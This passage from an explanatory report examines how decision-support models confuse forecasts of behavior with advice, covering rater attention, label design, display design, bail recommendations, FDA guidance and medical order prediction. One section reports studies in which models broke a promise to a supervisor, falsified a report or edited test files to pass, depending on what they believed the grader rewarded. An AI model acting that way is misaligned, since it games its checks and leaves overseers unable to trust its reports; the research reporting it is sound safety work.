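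In decision support, the developer rarely has to infer everything from behavior, because the system can ask the client what she wants. Her answers are behavior too, so the theorem applies to them, but the assumption that people mostly mean what they say after thinking it over is modest. A client who sees her aims written down can also correct them.

### How approval can favor the worse advice

When developers train a model on raters' choices between two answers, they typically fit a score to each answer so that the differences between scores match how often each answer wins. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens when raters have limited attention. In his model,

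log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer = η + β × (difference in value)

The number β is larger when the difference is easier to notice, and η covers habits such as favoring a familiar format. If raters split evenly, the two answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't show which is true, because the votes depend only on the sum.

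Uneven attention can even rank the wrong answer first. Suppose A is the best of three pieces of advice, but its technical language makes it hard to compare with the others. B is fairly good and easy to read. C is also easy to read but contains a glaring mistake. Each pair gets 100 votes.

| Comparison | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52 | 48 |
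| A against C | 55 | 45 |
| B against C | 90 | 10 |

The majority is right every time. But when all pairs have the same number of votes, the standard method ranks answers by their total votes, and B has 138, A has 107 and C has 55. B therefore gets the highest score, and a model trained on these scores learns to give advice like B.

Xing constructs a similar reversal and looks for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The votes were more circular than chance would explain, meaning that no single score for each model could reproduce them. Uneven attention would cause this, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

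### Advice that becomes a forecast of approval

Raters and scoring programs consistently score some kinds of output higher than others, and a capable model can learn to predict which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its *grader*, the process that scores its output, and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's aims.

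To tell them apart, the researchers retrained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The researchers trained the preferences in because a model might recognize a prompt stating them as a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although completing its programming task meant breaking the promise.

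The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, the late version's behavior again depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader.

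One possible explanation is that later versions simply absorb documents better. The researchers checked this with harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's preference became more influential during training, but conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and the company's leadership, changed the results much less. The method also usually gave the right answer for models deliberately trained to please a particular party. The main limitations are that the upward trend comes from a single training run, without safety training, and that most of the tasks were short programming exercises.

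Rewarding a model for results can have the same effect if the measure of those results is imperfect. Redwood Research trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and the model learned to pass by editing the test files. When Højmark and colleagues reversed the grader's supposed preference on one point of style, this model's use of that style changed by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Kimi K2.5, given the same kind of training, showed a smaller increase, from 2 points before the training to 15 after.

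None of these experiments tested advice, but the same thing could plausibly happen there. Suppose the people who rate a model's policy advice tend to like caution. A reward-seeking model asked "Should we offer a deal?" will give the answer those raters would prefer. Its recommendation is then a forecast of the behavior of a rater who has no part in the dispute. The client may not notice, because the model would also give the kind of reasons that raters like. To check for this, a developer could adapt the experiment by retraining one copy of the model on documents about raters who like caution and another on documents about raters who like boldness. If the two copies give different recommendations, their advice depends on what raters like.

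### Labels for facts and labels for judgments

Another approach is to have people label only the facts of each case and then derive the judgment with a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared this with asking people for the judgment directly. They wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each listed three forbidden features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each policy, they took 2,000 pictures or comments and had two groups of online workers label them, with 20 workers from each group labeling every item. One group marked which features were present without seeing the policy, and the researchers counted a violation if there was at least one. The other group saw the policy and judged whether the item broke it.

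The factual labels produced more violations under all four codes, although in principle the two methods should give the same verdicts. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Telling the factual group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues think people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

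The difference between the two sets of labels carried over to models trained on them. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set and tested them against direct verdicts on new items. Those trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For online comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%, although results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

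Suppose 12 of 20 workers in the factual group call a dog large, but only 9 of the 20 who see the rule think the dog breaks it. If the majority decides each label, the model trained on the factual group's answers learns to ban the dog, and the model trained on the other group's answers learns to allow it.

The experiment shows that labels collected for one question may be wrong for another, even when a simple rule seems to connect them. However, the factual labels aren't forecasts of behavior, and the direct verdicts aren't quite advice, because a model trained on them predicts what a typical worker would decide, which may be too lenient for a landlord who wants strict enforcement. The workers all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the classifiers were small by current standards. No independent replication seems to have appeared, so the size of the effect in today's language models is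 unknown.

### Two labels for each case

A developer who wants both forecasts and advice should collect two labels for each case: what the actor did, and what an adviser should have recommended given the information available at the time.

| Case | What the actor did | What an adviser should have recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A driver's insurer charges 30% more than a rival for the same cover. | Renewed the policy | Switch to the rival |
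| A town can repair a bridge for 1 million now or for 5 million in ten years. | Postponed the repair | Repair it now |
| A shop owner learns that her wiring is unsafe. | Called an electrician | Call an electrician |

The first two are *divergence cases*, in which what people do differs from what they should do, and the training set needs many of them. If the two labels agree in 95% of cases, a model that copies its forecast into its advice will be right 95% of the time, so training will do little to teach it the difference. If they agree in only half, the same model will be wrong half the time. But the training set also needs some cases where the labels agree, or the model could learn to recommend the opposite of whatever it predicts.

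However, adding more cases where people act unwisely can bias the forecasts. Suppose people act unwisely in 10 of 100 cases, and the developer includes each of those cases nine times to balance the other 90. A forecasting model trained on this set would predict that people act unwisely 50% of the time instead of 10%. The developer can avoid this by giving each copy one-ninth of the normal weight when training the model to forecast, or by using only the original 100 cases for that training.

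The developer should score forecasts only against what the actor did, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and should not have them rated by people who might prefer a more pleasant prediction.

Advice is harder to score because the records contain only the result of the option taken. For a common decision, such as when to plant, the developer can compare average results for each option, preferably from a randomized trial, which rules out confounders. For a rare decision, experts can judge the reasons for the advice, checking whether it compared the available options, relied on sound conditional forecasts and served the client's stated aims. They should do this before they learn the outcome, so that they don't reward a lucky gamble. They also need enough time, because by Xing's calculations, halving raters' attention to a difference roughly quadruples the number of votes needed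 to detect it. Expert ratings are still a form of approval, though, so a model can learn to predict them too.

Researchers have tried several parts of this design separately. Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels in classifiers, Paster and colleagues trained models on average results in games, and Centaur's developers trained a language model on recorded choices. Bhargava and colleagues offer a pattern for the paired questions, but they released their 697 cases only for evaluation, and because the cases are invented, they include no record of what people did. Nobody appears to have combined these parts by training a decision-support model on both labels, with many divergence cases, and then measuring the quality of its forecasts and its advice.

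### One model or two

With one model, the developer marks each training question as a request for a forecast or for advice. This is cheaper than training separate models, and both tasks can draw on the same knowledge. One model can separate the two tasks to some extent, but it doesn't do so automatically. On Bhargava and colleagues' separation score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14. The main risk is that training the advice on approval also changes the forecasts, because both tasks use the same parameters. Balagopalan and colleagues had each classifier predict the features and the verdict together, but they didn't compare this with using separate models, so their results don't show the effect of sharing one.

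Alternatively, the developer can start with two copies of the same base model, train one only on behavior and never on ratings, and train the other to advise using the first copy's conditional forecasts as input. A large developer should be able to afford this, since Højmark and colleagues retrained 36 copies of each version of o3 for their experiments. A buyer can test the forecaster separately, and the developer can update the adviser without changing the forecasts. This seems the safer choice when the forecasts concern behavior that raters dislike, such as retaliation or broken promises.

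Even when the forecaster and the adviser are separate models, the adviser may ignore the forecasts it receives. In the dispute between two governments, the forecaster might put the chance that the rival backs down at 0.4, while the adviser writes as if it were much higher. The developer can test for this by changing only that number. The adviser should recommend offering a deal when the forecast is 0.4 or 0.7, and holding firm when it is 0.8.

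## Showing users a forecast, a recommendation or both

Users may confuse a system's forecasts with its advice even if the system produces them separately. A minister who reads "80% of governments in your position hold firm" may take the figure as a reason to hold firm, either because she assumes such a common choice must be right or because she simply follows what others do.

### Inferring "ought" from "is"

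Tworek and Cimpian (2016) studied why people tend to think that common practices are good. In one study, 122 adults in the United States read factual passages about habits such as eating pizza and driving to work, then rated whether it was good, or as it should be, that so many people did these things. Participants who tended to explain customs by the nature of the things involved gave higher ratings (r = 0.30). An example of such an explanation is that we give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful. Tworek and Cimpian attribute the custom more to businesses needing a flower they could import in bulk in February.

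To test whether explanations affect approval, the researchers recruited another 267 adults and had some of them read statements that attributed customs to advertising or historical accident. These participants then rated the habits 5.45 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.78 in a control group. The difference is small (d = 0.27), but a similar experiment with children aged four to seven also found a difference. No group read the passages without the statistics, so we can't tell from these studies how much a percentage on a screen raises approval.

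A designer could still use the result by showing the reason for a habit next to its frequency. "80% held firm, mostly against weak rivals" gives the minister less reason than "80% held firm" to think that holding firm is right in general.

### Copying what others do

The best-known field experiment on copying took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing more than a ton of fossilized wood a month. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues put marked pieces of wood along three paths, rotated four signs among the entrances, and counted the missing pieces every two hours. The study covered 2,655 visitors over five weekends.

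| Message on the sign | Pieces stolen | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |

The sign about past thefts had the highest theft rate. It was significantly higher than the 4.00% for the other three signs combined, but not significantly higher than the rate for the sign about visitors who left the wood. The tests treated every piece of wood as independent, although one visitor could take several. Each sign was up for only 12 to 15 two-hour periods, so a few visitors who took many pieces could have changed the ranking.

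According to a Macmillan textbook caption, visitors took more wood with the sign about past thefts than with no sign. The 2006 paper has no such comparison, because every path had a sign. It shows that the messages had different effects, but not whether mentioning past thefts is worse than having no sign.

The park's own sign accurately stated that thefts came to 14 tons of wood a year, but fewer than 5% of visitors took any. With about a million visitors a year, even that small share can remove a lot. A decision-support screen can mislead in the same way if it displays "thousands of patients stop taking this drug" without showing how many continue.

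Park officials kept their sign after the experiment because visitors told rangers that hearing about the thefts would make them less likely to steal. People may be poor judges of how such information affects them. For *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about what other people did predicted their behavior better than their other beliefs did, yet they rated other people's behavior as the least important influence. To find out whether a forecast sways users, a developer should therefore compare the decisions of users who see it with those of users who don't, instead of asking them.

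### Forecasts that change the behavior they describe

If readers react to a forecast, publishing it can make it wrong. Suppose 55% of voters intend to choose a certain candidate, but some voters like to back a winner. If a pollster publishes the share P, the candidate's actual share is

V = 0.55 + 0.2 × (P − 0.5)

A forecast of 55% would be correct if the pollster kept it private, but publishing it raises the candidate's result to 56%. If the pollster instead publishes 56.25%, the candidate gets exactly 56.25%.

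The social scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published forecast can match the result even when voters react to it, provided the result changes without sudden jumps as the published figure changes. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some figure in that range. To find that figure, the pollster has to know how voters will react.

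Simon's condition can fail when the forecast is about a single decision maker. Suppose a government wants to be unpredictable, so it holds firm if the published probability that it will hold firm is below 0.5, and offers a deal otherwise. Then no published probability is accurate, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the government certain to hold firm and any other forecast makes it certain to offer a deal.

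There can also be several accurate forecasts. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings if a newspaper predicts 10%, but 98% will do so if it predicts 98%. Either forecast would come true, so the newspaper can't use accuracy to decide which to publish. Its decision would determine whether the bank survives.

Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They distinguish a *performatively stable* model, which predicts best given the behavior that its own release produces, from a *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest error after accounting for how each model changes behavior. In the bank example, both forecasts are stable. But if we compute the Brier score for each customer, the forecast of 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the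 forecast of 98% scores 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02. The 98% forecast is therefore optimal, even though it destroys the bank, because people are easier to predict in a panic.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A developer can reduce the problem by scoring forecasts on cases where none of the people affected saw them. To measure the effect of showing a forecast, the developer can withhold it from a random group of users. Measuring this effect matters most where users' actions make the forecast come true, as when doctors stop treating a patient whose predicted chance of survival is low.

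### Risk scores and recommendations in court

Adding a recommendation can change a decision even if the user already has the forecast. Courts are a good place to study this effect because a risk score predicts what a defendant will do, and a separate rule turns the score into a recommended action. A government can add or change the rule without changing the prediction.

Kentucky added a recommendation to an existing forecast in 2011. Court officers were already scoring defendants from 0 to 24, mostly on their criminal history, to predict whether they would miss court or be arrested again before trial. An officer then phoned a judge and could report the risk as low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). In June a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring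 unchanged.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that the scores didn't determine where the cutoff should be. The law recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32%. To match judges' existing practice, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. The recommendation would then have been a forecast used as advice, because it would have come from the judges' own habits.

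Albright compared bail decisions before and after the law in about 131,000 cases. Relative to the change for high-risk defendants, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. Judges already knew the risk level, so the increase suggests that the recommendation did more than pass on information about risk.

Albright also made a narrower comparison between defendants just below and just above the cutoff, whose predicted risk was almost the same. After the law, those below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for the group below and "high" for the group above. Albright therefore estimates that the recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail near the cutoff by 6.2 percentage points. This is an increase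 of about 40%, since defendants with a risk score of 14 got lenient bail only 16% of the time.

The law also required that judges be told the risk level, which could explain some of the increase. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and puts the recommendation's own effect near the cutoff at 30% to 40% after allowing for this. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could recognize as low-risk without a score. The main weakness is that the data include less than three months before the law took effect, so the estimates for that period are imprecise.

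Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that she followed the state's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for this. Judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, and went back to normal soon afterward.

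Other explanations are possible. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, although a few words were enough. They may also have taken the law as a sign of how lenient the legislature wanted them to be. A software company's recommendation carries no such authority, so it might have less effect.

The Kentucky law seems to have had a much smaller effect on jail numbers. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Albright studied only the first bail decision in each case, which a judge can revise later. So a recommendation can have a large effect on the decision it addresses without achieving what its designers wanted.

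### Four ways to present the same analysis

A system advising a government in a dispute could present its analysis in at least four ways.

| Display | What the government sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | The chance of each response by the rival | The government may weigh the chances badly or treat a forecast as advice. |
| Recommendation only | "Offer a deal" | The government can't check the forecasts or values behind it. |
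| Both, with labels | The rival's likely responses, then the advice | The government may read the advice and skip the rest. |
| Evidence for and against each option | Reasons for and against both holding firm and offering a deal | The government may make a worse choice than the system would have recommended. |

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the last of these under the name *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most explainable AI systems give an answer and then the reasons for it. In Miller's design, the user chooses which possibilities to explore, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. It can also rule out unlikely possibilities or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any.

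Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with online participants who had to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house. One group also saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels. The measure of evidence was

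weight of evidence = log [P(fact | price level) / P(fact | any other price level)]

If 60% of high-priced houses are new but only 20% of other houses are, being new has a weight of log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, in favor of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price.

Participants who saw evidence on all three levels made more accurate judgments than the other two groups. Compared with the group that saw the model's answer, they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong (*over-reliance*) but slightly more likely to depart from it when it was right (*under-reliance*).

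Whether that improves decisions overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a new display makes users reject an additional 5% of the correct answers and an additional 40% of the wrong ones, and that users who reject a wrong answer always find the right one. If the model is right in 60 of 100 cases, the display causes 3 wrong decisions and prevents 16. If the model is right in 90 cases, it causes 4.5 and prevents only 4. As models improve, a display that encourages users to think for themselves may make their decisions worse.

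The result may also depend on how willing users are to study the evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a version that showed evidence only when participants asked for it. Their decisions did not improve significantly, and many made little use of the evidence.

These experiments are less informative about advice than their wording suggests. Le and colleagues call the model's answer a "recommendation", but "this house will sell for a high price" is a forecast and doesn't tell anyone whether to buy the house. The system for skin lesions in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also stops short of advice. It lists plausible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and the doctor still has to choose a treatment. Albright's study is more relevant because the recommendation was an action, but it didn't test labels or evidence for each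 option.

The timing of the display also matters. Le and colleagues review studies in which users made a provisional decision before seeing the system's answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. These methods reduced over-reliance, but they could take longer and lower users' trust. Radiologists who decided first were less likely to use the system's advice, even when it was more accurate than they were.

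### The FDA's rules on recommendations and risk scores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. Such software must meet four criteria:

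1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's judgment or provides recommendations, without replacing or directing that judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

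A list of treatment options can meet the third criterion, even if the software ranks them, but a single specific output does not. FDA says it won't enforce device requirements for software that gives a single output if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. FDA could withdraw the exception, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out.

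FDA has become more permissive about risk scores. In its 2022 guidance, it stated that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific output and therefore failed the third criterion. The new guidance drops that statement. Its examples of software that qualifies for the exception include a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would still regulate the same program as a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

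FDA lists this risk score as an example of software that provides "only one recommendation", although a risk score isn't a recommendation. FDA focuses more on urgency than on the difference between forecasts and advice. It reasons that a professional with little time can't review the basis for an output and is more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This can lead the professional to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

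Complying with the guidance therefore doesn't guarantee that users can tell forecasts from advice. The fourth criterion helps, because FDA recommends disclosing the software's inputs, method, data, test results and any missing information about the patient. A doctor could then discover that a ranked list of drugs reflects how often other doctors prescribe them. But the guidance doesn't prohibit ranking them that way. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, so the rules for language models may change.

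### A sample screen

In the dispute between two governments, a labeled display can give the conditional forecasts, the reasons for and against each option, and then the advice. It should leave out the 80% chance that the government will hold firm, because that figure might tempt the government to copy its predecessors. The text below combines labels with evidence for each option, but its wording is untested, so a developer should check whether it leads to better decisions than a simpler screen.

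A screen can show a forecast and a recommendation under separate headings. Suppose a user must either hold firm against a rival or offer it a deal. Under "Forecast: what the rival is likely to do", the screen shows that if the user holds firm, there is a 40% chance that the rival backs down and a 60% chance that it escalates. If the user offers a deal, there is a 70% chance that the rival accepts and a 30% chance that it refuses. A note explains that these figures estimate what the rival will do, whether or not it would be wise, and assume that the rival has not seen the screen. The screen then gives reasons for and against each option. Holding firm brings the best result (10) if the rival backs down, but escalation, the worst result (−20), is more likely. The rival will probably accept a deal (5), and a refusal does little harm (−2), but an accepted deal gains the user only half as much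 as the rival backing down. Under "Advice: what you should do", the screen recommends offering a deal because its expected value is 2.9, compared with −8 for holding firm. It asks the user to check the values behind this calculation, which the user's staff entered. It also shows what would change the advice. Holding firm would be better if the chance that the rival backs down were above 76%, but a lower chance that the rival accepts a deal would make no difference, because even a certain refusal (−2) is better than the expected result of holding firm. Finally, the screen lists an option not yet considered, which is to hold firm in public while offering a deal in private.

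An ally that wants to prepare for the government's decision needs a different screen:

> **Forecast of what the government will do**
>
> There is an 80% chance that the government will hold firm and a 20% chance that it will offer a deal. This estimate is based on what past leaders did in its position. It is not a view on what the government should do.

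## Medical advice built on records of what clinicians did

Developers can label a figure "forecast" or "advice" correctly only if they know which the model produces. In medicine this is often unclear, because a patient's record mixes facts about her illness with the decisions of the people treating her. A blood test result reflects her condition, while the order for the test reflects a doctor's suspicion, or perhaps only the hospital's routine. A model trained to predict the rest of the record learns to predict both the course of the illness and what clinicians will do.

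Clinicians' decisions alone reveal a lot about a patient's risk. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* describes models trained on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data that clinicians generate, such as the charges for the first day's care. The models predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.89, close to published models that used full medical records. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If a doctor orders close monitoring because she is worried, a model can predict a higher risk from the order without any data on the reason for her worry, and its warning then adds little to what she already believes.

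### Predicted orders presented as recommendations

Hospital doctors order tests, drugs and procedures through a computer. Many hospitals offer them *order sets*, checklists that committees write for common situations such as a pneumonia admission. Committees struggle to keep the checklists up to date, so researchers have built software that learns from past orders and suggests new ones, much as an online shop suggests what similar customers bought.

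In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the records of 57,624 Stanford patients to predict which of 1,639 possible orders a doctor will place in the next 24 hours. Doctors went on to place about 32% of the orders it suggested, a measure called *precision*, and its suggestions covered 47% of the orders they placed. The hospital's order sets covered about the same share, but their precision was only 15%. An earlier system, described in *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models*, had a precision of 24%, compared with 16% for order sets.

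The recommenders forecast doctors' orders better than order sets do, but this doesn't make them better advisers, because the tests treated whatever the doctor did as the right answer. Suppose a committee adds a drug that prevents blood clots to an order set because doctors often forget it. Every time a doctor forgets the drug, the order set's precision falls. Wang and colleagues write that order sets with low precision contain extraneous items that could lead to unnecessary testing, but that follows only if the doctors were right to leave those items out. They also acknowledge that doctors make mistakes and that their decisions are therefore "not a true gold standard".

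*Deep into Laboratory* proposes using a recommender trained on records of clinical practice to keep doctors from ordering too many or too few laboratory tests. But if doctors order too many tests, a model that accurately predicts their orders will also suggest too many.

Researchers at an academic hospital compared order lists learned from 2010 to 2013 records with clinical guidelines. They trained one recommender on the patients of all doctors and another on the patients of doctors with unusually low patient mortality. For six common reasons for admission, they measured how well each recommender ranked the orders that guidelines call for above other orders. The lists learned from all doctors' patients had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the lists learned from low-mortality doctors' patients and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's order sets.

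Common practice therefore matched the guidelines fairly well. Pooling many doctors' decisions may even out their individual errors, although the recommender trained on all doctors also had five times as many patients to learn from. But a high AUC can hide an important omission. Suppose a guideline calls for 10 of 1,000 possible orders, and a recommender ranks nine of them at the top and the tenth, which doctors usually forget, in the middle. Its AUC is 0.95, but no doctor will scroll far enough to see the tenth order.

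Doctors may often leave guidelines unused. *The Effect of Implementation of Guideline Order Bundles* reports that doctors in one health system used many guideline-based order sets in fewer than half of eligible visits. Some doctors may have ordered the same treatments one by one, so they could have followed the guidelines more often than they used the order sets.

A hospital can look for omissions in its order sets by checking them against a source other than past orders. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* describes software that compares every item in an order set with outside evidence and suggests changes for experts to review. Predicted orders are still useful for saving doctors typing, if the screen labels them "orders that doctors often place for patients like this".

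### Models that continue a patient's record

Epic Systems, whose software many hospitals use for their records, has trained much larger models on Cosmos, its database of de-identified records from more than 300 million patients. These models work like a base language model but predict medical events instead of words. An event can be a diagnosis, a drug order, a test result or the passage of time. To estimate the chance that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, a user has the model generate, say, 80 continuations of her record and counts how many include a return.

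*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek et al., 2025) introduced the first of these models, trained on data from 118 million patients. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham et al., 2026) describes a successor that has about four times as many parameters and also covers children. In one test, the new model received an adult patient's history up to the start of a visit and predicted what the staff would do during it. The score rises with the share of predicted orders that the staff placed and the share of actual orders that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers compared the model with a simple method that repeats events from the patient's past.

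| What the model predicted | Model | Repeating the past |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests with numerical results, hospital stay | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Drug orders, hospital stay | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Drug orders, emergency visit | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Drug orders, office visit | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Nagarathnam and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the real record, so the scores measure agreement with usual practice. They did not score the predicted orders against guidelines. A hospital needs this kind of forecast to plan its laboratory staff or drug supplies, but a doctor deciding what to prescribe does not.

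Waxler and colleagues list errors in clinical practice among the limitations of their data. For most of the 18 diseases they tested, their model gave more than half of the patients who were later diagnosed at least a 10% chance of the diagnosis beforehand. They caution that these predictions may reflect tests that the patients' doctors were already running. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such systems, notes more generally that the recorded future "is not purely biological".

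### Asking a chatbot for the next step

A general chatbot has learned from textbooks and guidelines as well as from descriptions of practice, so its answer to "What is the next step?" could reflect either. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) assesses medical AI against evidence-based recommendations, which are a better standard than clinicians' past orders. But to tell whether a chatbot follows the recommendations or common practice, a tester needs cases where the two differ, such as a cough for which most local doctors prescribe antibiotics but the guideline recommends waiting.

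The doctor's own opinion can also influence a model's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study of clinical reasoning by language models, tested whether models carried a clinician's suggested next step into their own plans, and found that the input pushed them toward both good and bad advice. If a doctor tells a chatbot her plan and it agrees, it may be repeating her plan rather than giving an independent second opinion. She can avoid this by asking for its recommendation before describing her plan.

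A prompt in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses common practice more carefully. It gives physicians' average ratings of various preventive services and adds, "Treat these means as a reference only; revise but do not copy them." It also sets the aim of benefiting the patient as much as possible within the limits of a visit.

The prompt illustrates two versions of this aim with five services that would add 0.80, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10 years of life. An "efficient" adviser recommends only the first two, which add 0.55 years each on average. A "comprehensive" one recommends the first four, which add 1.60 years in total. Both use the same forecasts but give different advice because their aims differ. The efficient aim needs better wording, because an adviser told to maximize the average gain should recommend only the first service, since 0.80 is higher than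 0.55. A limit on the length of the visit would express the trade-off better.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

Doctors' decisions also affect predictions of outcomes, even when the model never outputs an order. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

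The pattern was real because hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and perhaps other dangerous ones that nobody could see. They chose the less accurate logistic regression because they could inspect and correct it.

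Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on data from the same project and found the asthma pattern again. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspect these patterns have a similar cause.

The pattern was fine as a forecast. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the model was correct for actuarial use but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, while a doctor thinking of sending a patient home needs to know the patient's risk without that care.

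The following invented numbers show how much this can matter.

| Patients | Usual care | Deaths with usual care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with asthma | Intensive care | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) |
| 800 without asthma | Ordinary ward | 96 (12%) | 160 (20%) |

Suppose the hospital has to send 200 of these patients home and chooses those with the lowest predicted risk. It sends home everyone with asthma, expecting 10 of them to die, but 50 do. With the 96 deaths among the other patients, the total is 146. If the hospital had instead sent home 200 of the other patients at random, 122 patients would have died: 10 with asthma, 72 of the others kept in hospital, and 40 of those sent home. Hospital care lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 8 for the rest. Nobody could work out either figure from the model's predictions of 5% and 12%.

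Deleting asthma from the model only partly fixes the problem. The model would then score patients with asthma like everyone else and predict a risk of 12%, less than half of the true 25% at home. An expert could raise the figure by hand, but the records don't show by how much, because so few of these patients went home. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If so, treatment explains only part of their lower risk, and the right correction is even harder to estimate.

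### Accurate predictions that harm patients

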